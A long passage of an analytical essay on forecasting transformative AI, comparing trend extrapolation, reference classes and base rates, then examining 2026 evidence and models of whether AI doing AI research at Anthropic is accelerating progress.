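| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, but slowly |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly |

Most of his remaining tests were also negative. For the signs that did appear, he calculated that recent trends would take about a century to reach the levels explosive growth requires. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and the published version kept that conclusion.

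Jones and Tonetti's later figures are further evidence against an approaching singularity. They show computers and related equipment receiving a smaller share of American business income than in 2000. Nordhaus used a slightly different measure, but this share should also rise if computing is taking over from other inputs.

The tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to explosive growth, but weaker evidence about AI, because nearly all the data come from decades when computers could replace people in only a narrow range of tasks. The estimate of a century also comes from extending slow trends in a straight line. If AI systems began to replace workers across most of the economy, capital's share of income could rise as much in a few years as Nordhaus expected in several decades.

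## How well extrapolation has worked, and how to choose the comparison

We can also judge forecasts based on past trends by checking how earlier ones turned out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about forecasting accuracy rely on anecdotes. Optimists list old forecasts that now look prescient, and pessimists list ones that failed badly. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results.

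The anecdotes include forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a forecaster who thinks growth generally follows an S-curve, expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent of the population. By early 2025 it had reached about 92 percent in the United States. Both examples come from *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts.

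Some researchers have tested extrapolation systematically, and it often works quite well. All of their tests covered periods when people did the thinking, though a few included other large changes.

### Essays and Christmas shopping

*Outside View as Conversation-Halter* summarises the planning experiments that gave the outside view much of its reputation. In one, a group described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group only gave a date, on average four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline, so they already knew enough to make an accurate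 forecast.

These experiments are a good reason to check one's own record before trusting a plan. But they involved the same students doing much the same work under the same sort of deadline. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. The experiments provide no evidence about when a student will finish if an AI system writes the essay.

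### The falling cost of technology

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected between 10 and 39 years of annual costs and production for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They pretended to be in some past year, fitted a rule to the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. This is called hindcasting. They tested six rules, of which these two matter most here:

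Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × (total production to date)^(−w)

Here t is time, and B, m and w are numbers fitted to each technology. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time total production doubles, whether that takes one year or ten.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. A good fit to the past is therefore much weaker evidence than a good forecast, and a good fit to the past is what Hanson and Roodman both achieved with their growth models.

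Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using Moore's law and data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

The two laws performed almost equally well because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If total production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law gives the same forecasts as Moore's law, with w = m/g. Their forecasts differ only when g changes. Suppose total production has been growing by 20 percent a year while cost has fallen by 10 percent a year. Then robots start building factories, and total production grows by 44 percent a year, as much as it used to grow in two years. Moore's law still predicts that cost will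 fall by 10 percent a year, but Wright's law now predicts 19 percent. After ten years, cost is 35 percent of its original level under Moore's law and 12 percent under Wright's.

We can't use data from years of steady growth to decide which forecast to believe, just as we can't use human records to learn the effect of another kind of mind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one of the two laws forecasts badly, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

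Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong such forecasts should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each forecast they used only the six most recent years of costs, and they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated size of a yearly shock, is

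(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. Inside the bracket, the τ term represents new shocks, and the τ²/m term represents the error in estimating the trend itself, which matters more the further ahead one looks. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 16 yearly changes |
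|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The real squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one too. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this persistence and used 33 years of data on solar panels, they found a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their figures imply a median price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013. The 95 percent range runs from about 2 cents to $1.20, roughly a sixtyfold spread, even though solar panels have a long and fairly steady record.

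Some of the technologies went through structural breaks, but Farmer and Lafond found that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. The method probably looks somewhat better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond decided whether each technology was improving by using its full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One technology they dropped was nuclear power, which became more expensive. Experts did badly there too, and for decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

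These trends continued through many changes in firms, materials and designs, which supports extending them. But people did the research throughout, and their progress varied widely between products. The cost of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year, while that of milk fell by about 2 percent. Much of the pace must therefore depend on the technology being improved, so AI systems doing research might speed up progress everywhere and still leave some products improving far more slowly than others.

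### When progress jumped

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for trends that broke. It collected suggestions of sudden progress and then searched for data on them. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of fishing hooks that suddenly became much stronger. In that case, the researchers might look up the hooks' strength, their price and how many fish one hook could catch. They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

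AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, and 15 of the trends had at least one large jump. Ten events caused a large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that each of these events brought more progress than another century at the old rate would have. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of the results, reports that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by 2,085 years of progress at the old rate.

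Such figures depend heavily on how fast progress was beforehand. If a speed has been improving by 0.1 percent a year, a sudden doubling equals about 700 years of progress at that rate, but at 40 percent a year it equals only two. An abrupt improvement in AI might therefore look small on this measure because AI was already improving fast.

The telegraph changed the cause of a trend, because messages that had crossed the ocean by ship now travelled as electric signals. Someone extending the record of ever faster ships would have predicted the telegraph's speed two thousand years too late. But people invented both the ships and the telegraph, so the case doesn't show what happens when AI does much of the thinking. AI Impacts also mostly investigated cases that already looked likely to contain a jump, so we can't use its results to estimate how often trends break. Farmer and Lafond's sample has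 the opposite problem, because it leaves out technologies that failed to improve.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Political forecasts are harder to test because few people write down probabilities and then wait decades to check them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast border changes.

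Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the event happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
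| Average score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average score of other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than other forecasters, and better than a rule that always gave the event's true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues' follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well forecasters separated the countries where the event happened from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specialists' scores on nuclear weapons fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while accuracy on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

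In an explanation discussed in the follow-up, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that long-range forecasts work when the causes are regular. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. The reasons borders change are much more varied.

The samples were very small, with 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Luck played a part too, since the specialists gave Iran, on average, a 52 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* notes that a nuclear Iran alone would not have wiped out their advantage, but that the advantage would have disappeared quickly if other countries in the region had followed.

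The 1988 forecasts spanned one great change, the collapse of the Soviet Union. But the questions about borders date only from 1997, after the Soviet Union had broken up, so nobody answering them had to forecast the breakup. Human leaders also continued to make the decisions after the collapse. Forecasters can still apply Treisman's explanation to AI by listing the causes of a trend and asking which of them would change. His example of something easier to predict over the long term than the short is the effect of economic development on democracy. If that effect depends on rich economies needing educated workers, AI could remove one of its causes.

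### Which past cases AI belongs with

To take an outside view of AI, a forecaster has to choose a reference class. The choice is difficult because every person or event belongs to many classes at once, as John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century. Suppose that 10 percent of 60-year-old smokers die within ten years, but only 3 percent of 60-year-olds who run marathons. These figures do not give the risk for a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons. Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps if doctors have followed thousands of smokers who run marathons, but three would be too few to give a reliable death rate.

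The narrowest useful comparison class for AI would be economies in which machines took over most of the thinking, but no such economy has existed. Every broader class ignores some feature of that situation that might matter.

| Class | Forecast for AI | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Computing keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate | People designed every generation of chips |
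| Farming and industry | Economic growth becomes perhaps a hundred times faster | Human brains stayed much the same |
| Electricity and computers | AI spreads over decades and growth stays near its old rate | Neither took over most human thinking |
| Failed prophecies of a new world | No transformation happens | Most prophets had no working technology to point to |
| Origin of life and of human intelligence | Change far exceeds anything in economic history | Nobody measured either in economic terms |

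A blogger called taw proposed comparing forecasts of a world transformed by AI with past beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and claimed that those beliefs had never come true. This is a fair warning against enthusiasm, since many people have expected the old order to end in their own generation. But the record is less damning than it looks, because people stop thinking of a radical forecast as a prophecy once it comes true. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but hardly anyone counts him among the prophets of doom.

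In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky suggested comparing AI to the origins of life and human intelligence, mainly to show how easily anyone could pick a comparison. Whatever happens, he wrote, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled one class and not the others. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that supported only weak and vague predictions. In the comments, while disagreeing with Hanson about aliens, he accused people of choosing a class to suit a conclusion they had already reached, then calling it the outside view to hide their reasoning. Hanson thought the obvious comparison was earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why not instead extend the trend of such contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, which would predict very peaceful aliens.

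His complaint is fair, but reasoning about causes has the same problem. A claim that cheap labour raises investment also relies on past cases, and someone has to judge whether they resemble the new one. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every major account of probability faces some form of this reference class problem. The best defence is to say which causes the old and new cases share. Farming and industry are a good comparison if growth depends on how many people can work and exchange ideas, because AI could increase that number, but a poor one if growth depends on adding land or moving workers out of villages.

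Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, proposed in a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, that people stop using the term. He had noticed them using it for trend extrapolation, trusting experts, averaging several models and even dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. Research on forecasting supports some of these methods much better than others, and the shared name makes the weak ones seem better supported than they are. The evidence here supports his proposal. The essay experiments support comparing a task with many similar tasks, and Farmer and Lafond's results support extending cost trends for a decade or so. Neither supports comparing AI with two economic revolutions or with the prophet Daniel.

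### Averaging over classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can give each one a weight and average their forecasts. Suppose the question is whether world output will grow by more than 30 percent in some year before 2060. For illustration, say that the class of electricity and computers implies a 2 percent chance, farming and industry 60 percent, and failed prophecies zero. With equal weights, the forecast is

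(2 + 60 + 0)/3 ≈ 21 percent

Other reasonable weights give very different answers.

| Weight on electricity and computers | Weight on farming and industry | Weight on failed prophecies | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 21% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 42% |

The forecast ranges from 4 to 42 percent even though nothing about AI has changed. It is always close to 0.6 times the weight given to farming and industry, so nearly all the disagreement is now about that weight. Averaging keeps a forecaster from being certain and makes clear what the dispute is about, but it can't determine what the weight should be.

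It is also better to report the chance of each outcome than a single number, because a single number can make the same beliefs look either wild or ordinary. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that output grows by 3 percent next year and a 10 percent chance that it grows a hundredfold. The average outcome is an economy nearly eleven times as large, which is far from either possibility, while the median outcome is growth of 3 percent.

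### Reasoning from ignorance

In a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson asked how likely artificial general intelligence would seem to someone who knew only when researchers had started trying to build it, that they had not yet succeeded, and roughly how often other ambitious research projects succeed. He dated the start of that effort to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

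Suppose this person began by giving the first year a 1 in N chance of success. Every year of failure then makes success in the next year seem a little less likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next k years is

k/(N + n + k − 1)

By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. With Davidson's central choice of N = 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent. It is about 9 percent if N is 100, and 1.5 percent if N is 1,000. Davidson also counted attempts by the growth in researchers and computing power instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so this method counts more attempts in the same period, and his overall estimate was about 8 percent.

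This method is useful for answering the claim that the chance must be one in a million, because sixty years of failure is too short a record to justify odds that low. But the choice of N depends on which other research projects one compares AI with, so the reference class problem returns in a milder form. The calculation also deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. That was a reasonable way to start in 2020, but much more evidence is available now, and a forecast should use it.

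### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof works like a low starting probability. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely to appear in a world where explosive growth is coming as in one where it isn't. Someone who gave explosive growth a 1 percent chance should move to about 9 percent, while someone who started at 20 percent should move to 71, even if they agree about the evidence. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would end at 91 and 99.6 percent, and the starting point would matter much less.

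Karnofsky argued in 2021 that forecasts of transformative AI this century should not face an especially heavy burden of proof, partly because the present is already very unusual. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 10^70 times as large, which is roughly the number of atoms in our galaxy. Steady growth must therefore end at some point, so someone who expects it to continue also needs to support that claim.

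The argument shows that steady growth can't be permanent, but it is much weaker evidence about this century. If growth has to change at some point in the next 82 centuries, and we know nothing else, the chance that it changes in this one is only about 1 in 80, and the change could be a slowdown. To justify a high probability, Karnofsky needs evidence about AI itself, which he did rely on elsewhere.

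Fisher and Severini place the burden of proof on people who expect AI to change society profoundly. They call these people "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". In their account, a transformationalist has to defend three claims: machines can be intelligent and we could recognise it, history continues to work in much the same way over very long periods, and technology will go on improving exponentially. Weak transformationalists think profound change is likely, while strong ones think it inevitable and so have to be certain of all three claims.

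This describes Kurzweil well, but not Yudkowsky, who expects a great change because he thinks history will stop working as it did. Davidson's model of explosive growth doesn't need an exponential trend to continue either, since output in that model accelerates once machines can replace workers. People who expect growth to stay near 2 percent also rely on a claim about long-run continuity. Fisher and Severini are right that certainty about a transformation is unjustified, but that doesn't make it safe to forecast that none will happen.

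### History or technology

Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that these disputes depend more on people's views of history than on technical knowledge. They say every side has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead one can sensibly forecast, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall. The long quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis supports Fisher and Severini's argument. The two used some of the same data, but Kurzweil saw an exponential curve where Modis saw the middle of an S-curve.

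They also doubt that asking experts avoids the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his expectations on surveys of researchers. About 68 percent of respondents to one set of these surveys came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to answer. Even if the experts knew AI well, the dates they predicted could still reflect a shared picture of history.

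The three questions are more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. Employers can observe whether a machine can do the work, and wages and growth depend on that, though whether the machine is "really" intelligent may be a question for philosophers. Farmer and Lafond showed how to measure the growth in errors as forecasts reach further ahead, at least for technology costs. Economists can estimate whether obstacles to research are growing faster than researchers' ability to overcome them. Fisher and Severini themselves cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That figure describes human researchers, so the direct test is whether the decline slows or reverses in fields where AI systems do much of the research.

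Fisher and Severini point out that if governments and companies believe transformative AI is inevitable, each has a reason to spend heavily to get there first, and their spending makes it more likely. Publishing a trend can therefore help it continue, an effect no hindcast would detect. The Lucas critique also applies, because the trend would depend partly on what investors expect, and a few disappointing years could change their expectations.

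## Whether AI research has sped up where AI does the work

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems, so AI research offers a first direct test of the competing forecasts. If progress depends on calendar time or steady investment, AI should keep improving at its old rate however much of the research it does. If progress depends on the amount of thinking, it should keep accelerating as AI's share of the work grows. Progress could also speed up for a while and then level off, because even very fast researchers have to wait for computing power and experiments.

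There is little reason to expect a huge effect yet. By the weak-link arithmetic, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if AI instantly did 26 percent of the work, the share one leading company reported for August 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures come from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote about 30 percent of the code at Microsoft and Salesforce.

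Code is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic itself admits that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, considered a case where engineers used to spend half their time on code and each piece of code still needs as much planning and checking as before. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code gets less planning and checking, perhaps because engineers use it to try ideas they would once have skipped. Most of those ideas may be worth less than the ones they used to try.

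In September Anthropic published a broader measure. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated Claude's part in each on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it does everything. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result. Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, gives the monthly figures.

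| Month in 2026 | Share of the work that Claude led |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

By August Claude was leading or collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, but had not fully automated any of it. People still decided what to work on and how to divide the computing power.

Anthropic was measuring its own work here and used Claude to produce the ratings. When staff rated the same tasks, they agreed exactly with Claude 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members agreed exactly with each other only 35 percent of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore at least as consistent as people's, though staff and Claude could share a mistaken idea of how much Claude contributes.

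Other evidence about the share is thinner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced in September that the company had reached its goal for automated research, again by its own measurements. In January, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence, nearly all of which depended on what companies chose to release, was too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

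### Capability and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Globaia's figures for four leading models give a rough idea of the pace of improvement.

| Model | Released | Score | Points a year since the model above |
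|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 19 |

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Epoch AI dates the faster trend from early 2024. This timing makes it harder to credit AI with the acceleration, because Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code in 2024. Since GPT-5, AI's share of the work has grown enormously, but the pace has risen only slightly, and part of that rise comes from a single jump in November 2026.

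METR's time horizon shows a similar pattern. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the length of task, measured in human time, that a system completes half the time. The horizon grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. It doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days from 2023 onwards (sevenfold growth a year). Again, the speed-up began before AI did much of the research.

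The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR regards any measured horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, so it can't easily tell whether the trend has become steeper in the past few months. A long horizon also doesn't mean that a system is dependable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an early measurement in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the second figure would have been about 93 minutes, so it failed more short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

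More spending and new training methods could explain much of the progress on both measures. Developers have increased the computing power used to train leading models about fivefold a year since 2020. By one estimate, better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. Developers also began training models much more on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and benchmarks consist mostly of such problems.

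Steady growth in computing explains steady progress. Computing can explain a speedup only if it grows faster than before or if a developer trains one unusually large model. Todd warns that a single large training run can produce a jump that the developer can't keep repeating.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies use their best AI models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders could say little about the latest ones until November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made some evidence about them public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

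METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

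METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On that estimate, AI's contribution by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Claude had only taken over the 26 percent of work it led, progress could have been at most 1.35 times as fast, so its help with the rest must also have saved a lot of time. METR's interviews support this, since staff said progress came mainly from people using AI, not from AI working alone.

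Staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Even if the staff were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If their work had taken 55 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments had taken the other 45, doing their part 12 times as fast would only double the overall pace.

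That would fit the view that experiments and computing hold research back. However, METR found no clear sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Anthropic's earlier estimates were somewhat lower. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The system card, or testing and safety report, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's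 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models.

Much therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test. Thezvi, who is convinced of the acceleration, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one step up, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. An unusually large training run might produce a single step like that.

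METR's estimate also depends on which developers are included, falling from 1.9 to 1.4 when every company's models are counted. Anthropic may have lagged behind its competitors in 2025 and then partly caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would have inflated their old scores and made 1.4 too low. The estimate is also sensitive to the baseline. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, its recent pace of 29 points a year would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data.

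The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. The result also depends on the index's scale. In chess, for instance, a program's rating can rise in a straight line while its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. The claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one assumes that, without the acceleration, progress would have continued in a straight line on this index.

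Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence made checking harder, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but it means that the best evidence about whether the old trend still holds may stay secret for as long as it matters commercially.

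Research at Anthropic has probably sped up. The figures fit a pace somewhere between a third faster and three times as fast as before, with most of the increase probably due to AI, and they make a tenfold acceleration very unlikely. They don't show whether the pace will keep rising, because AI assistance could raise it once and then leave it at the new level.

### When a speed-up would sustain itself

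In 2026, several economists and philosophers published models of when AI research could keep accelerating by itself. Most start from the ideas production function, with A now standing for how efficiently AI systems use computing power. If efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues (NBER working paper 35155), AI does research as well as people do, so an explosion in AI research again requires λ + φ to be above 1. This means that every doubling of the total research done so far has to more than double efficiency. The paper also includes feedback between AI and other industries.

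In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that such equations make an explosion look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose AI's ability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. In a continuous model, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, each adding A², ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite in every year. Ord proves that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if improvement cycles shorten towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to happen before that date. How much each cycle adds hardly matters, as long as ability keeps growing without limit.

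Ord doubts that generation times can shrink enough for ability to become infinite, since designing a better way to train models takes months and designing new chipmaking machines can take decades. He expects progress to speed up while AI shortens generation times, then continue at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. The change could still be large. If each generation doubled ability and generation times fell from a year to a month, ability would end up growing about 4,000-fold a year. But if the acceleration does stop at some point, a few months of rising growth rates aren't enough to predict how far it will go. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

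Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at the period when AI can do only some research tasks. In the simpler models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which he thinks implausible. He therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same computing over more and more tasks. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns are above 1:

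efficiency return = e/g

capability return = k × s × h/((1 − σ) × g)

Here g is the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli sets it at 0.86 a year, based on the growth of staff at AI companies. This is a continuous rate, equivalent to multiplying research effort by about 2.4 each year. The growth rate of efficiency, e, is 0.92. The time horizon grows at a rate h of 1.93, and s is the share of that growth due to better software, 46 percent. k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At its value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research that still needs people. He sets σ, which measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, at 0.61.

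These values give an efficiency return of 1.07 and a capability return of about 3.5. Both conditions hold, but efficiency meets its condition so narrowly that the result depends on which measurement of efficiency is used.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain in a year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
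| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on the model's size | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. More usefully, he found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

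He also concludes that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, but this is less certain because he assumes that AI automates every task shorter than its time horizon. The horizon rose from under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 17 hours in April 2026. By his formula, that rise should have automated about four-fifths of the research that still needed people. Anthropic's ratings show Claude taking on much more of the work in those months, but fully automating none of it by August. If long horizons on tests lead to finished research more slowly than he assumes, capability could be the obstacle.

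Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return from years when companies were hiring more people and also buying far more computing power for experiments. Some of the gains credited to the extra people may therefore have come from the extra experiments, a problem that recurs throughout this subject. A workforce of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would not get those gains. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out computing for experiments. He also counts better judgement about what to study as just another gain in efficiency, although AI that chose research directions better than any person might change the returns themselves.

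*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, another 2026 paper, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also distinguishes between capability and efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how research output changes as AI improves. This requires fewer assumptions about how research works but uses less historical data. Companies could provide the missing data by giving some research teams newer models than others and comparing their results.

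### How forecasters have done

Forecasts about AI's role in AI research have been wrong in both directions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months. Six months later, he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company's average was nearer 50 percent. By January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said the figure was 70 to 90 percent. The forecast was nearly right for Anthropic, though a few months late, but far too high for ordinary software firms.

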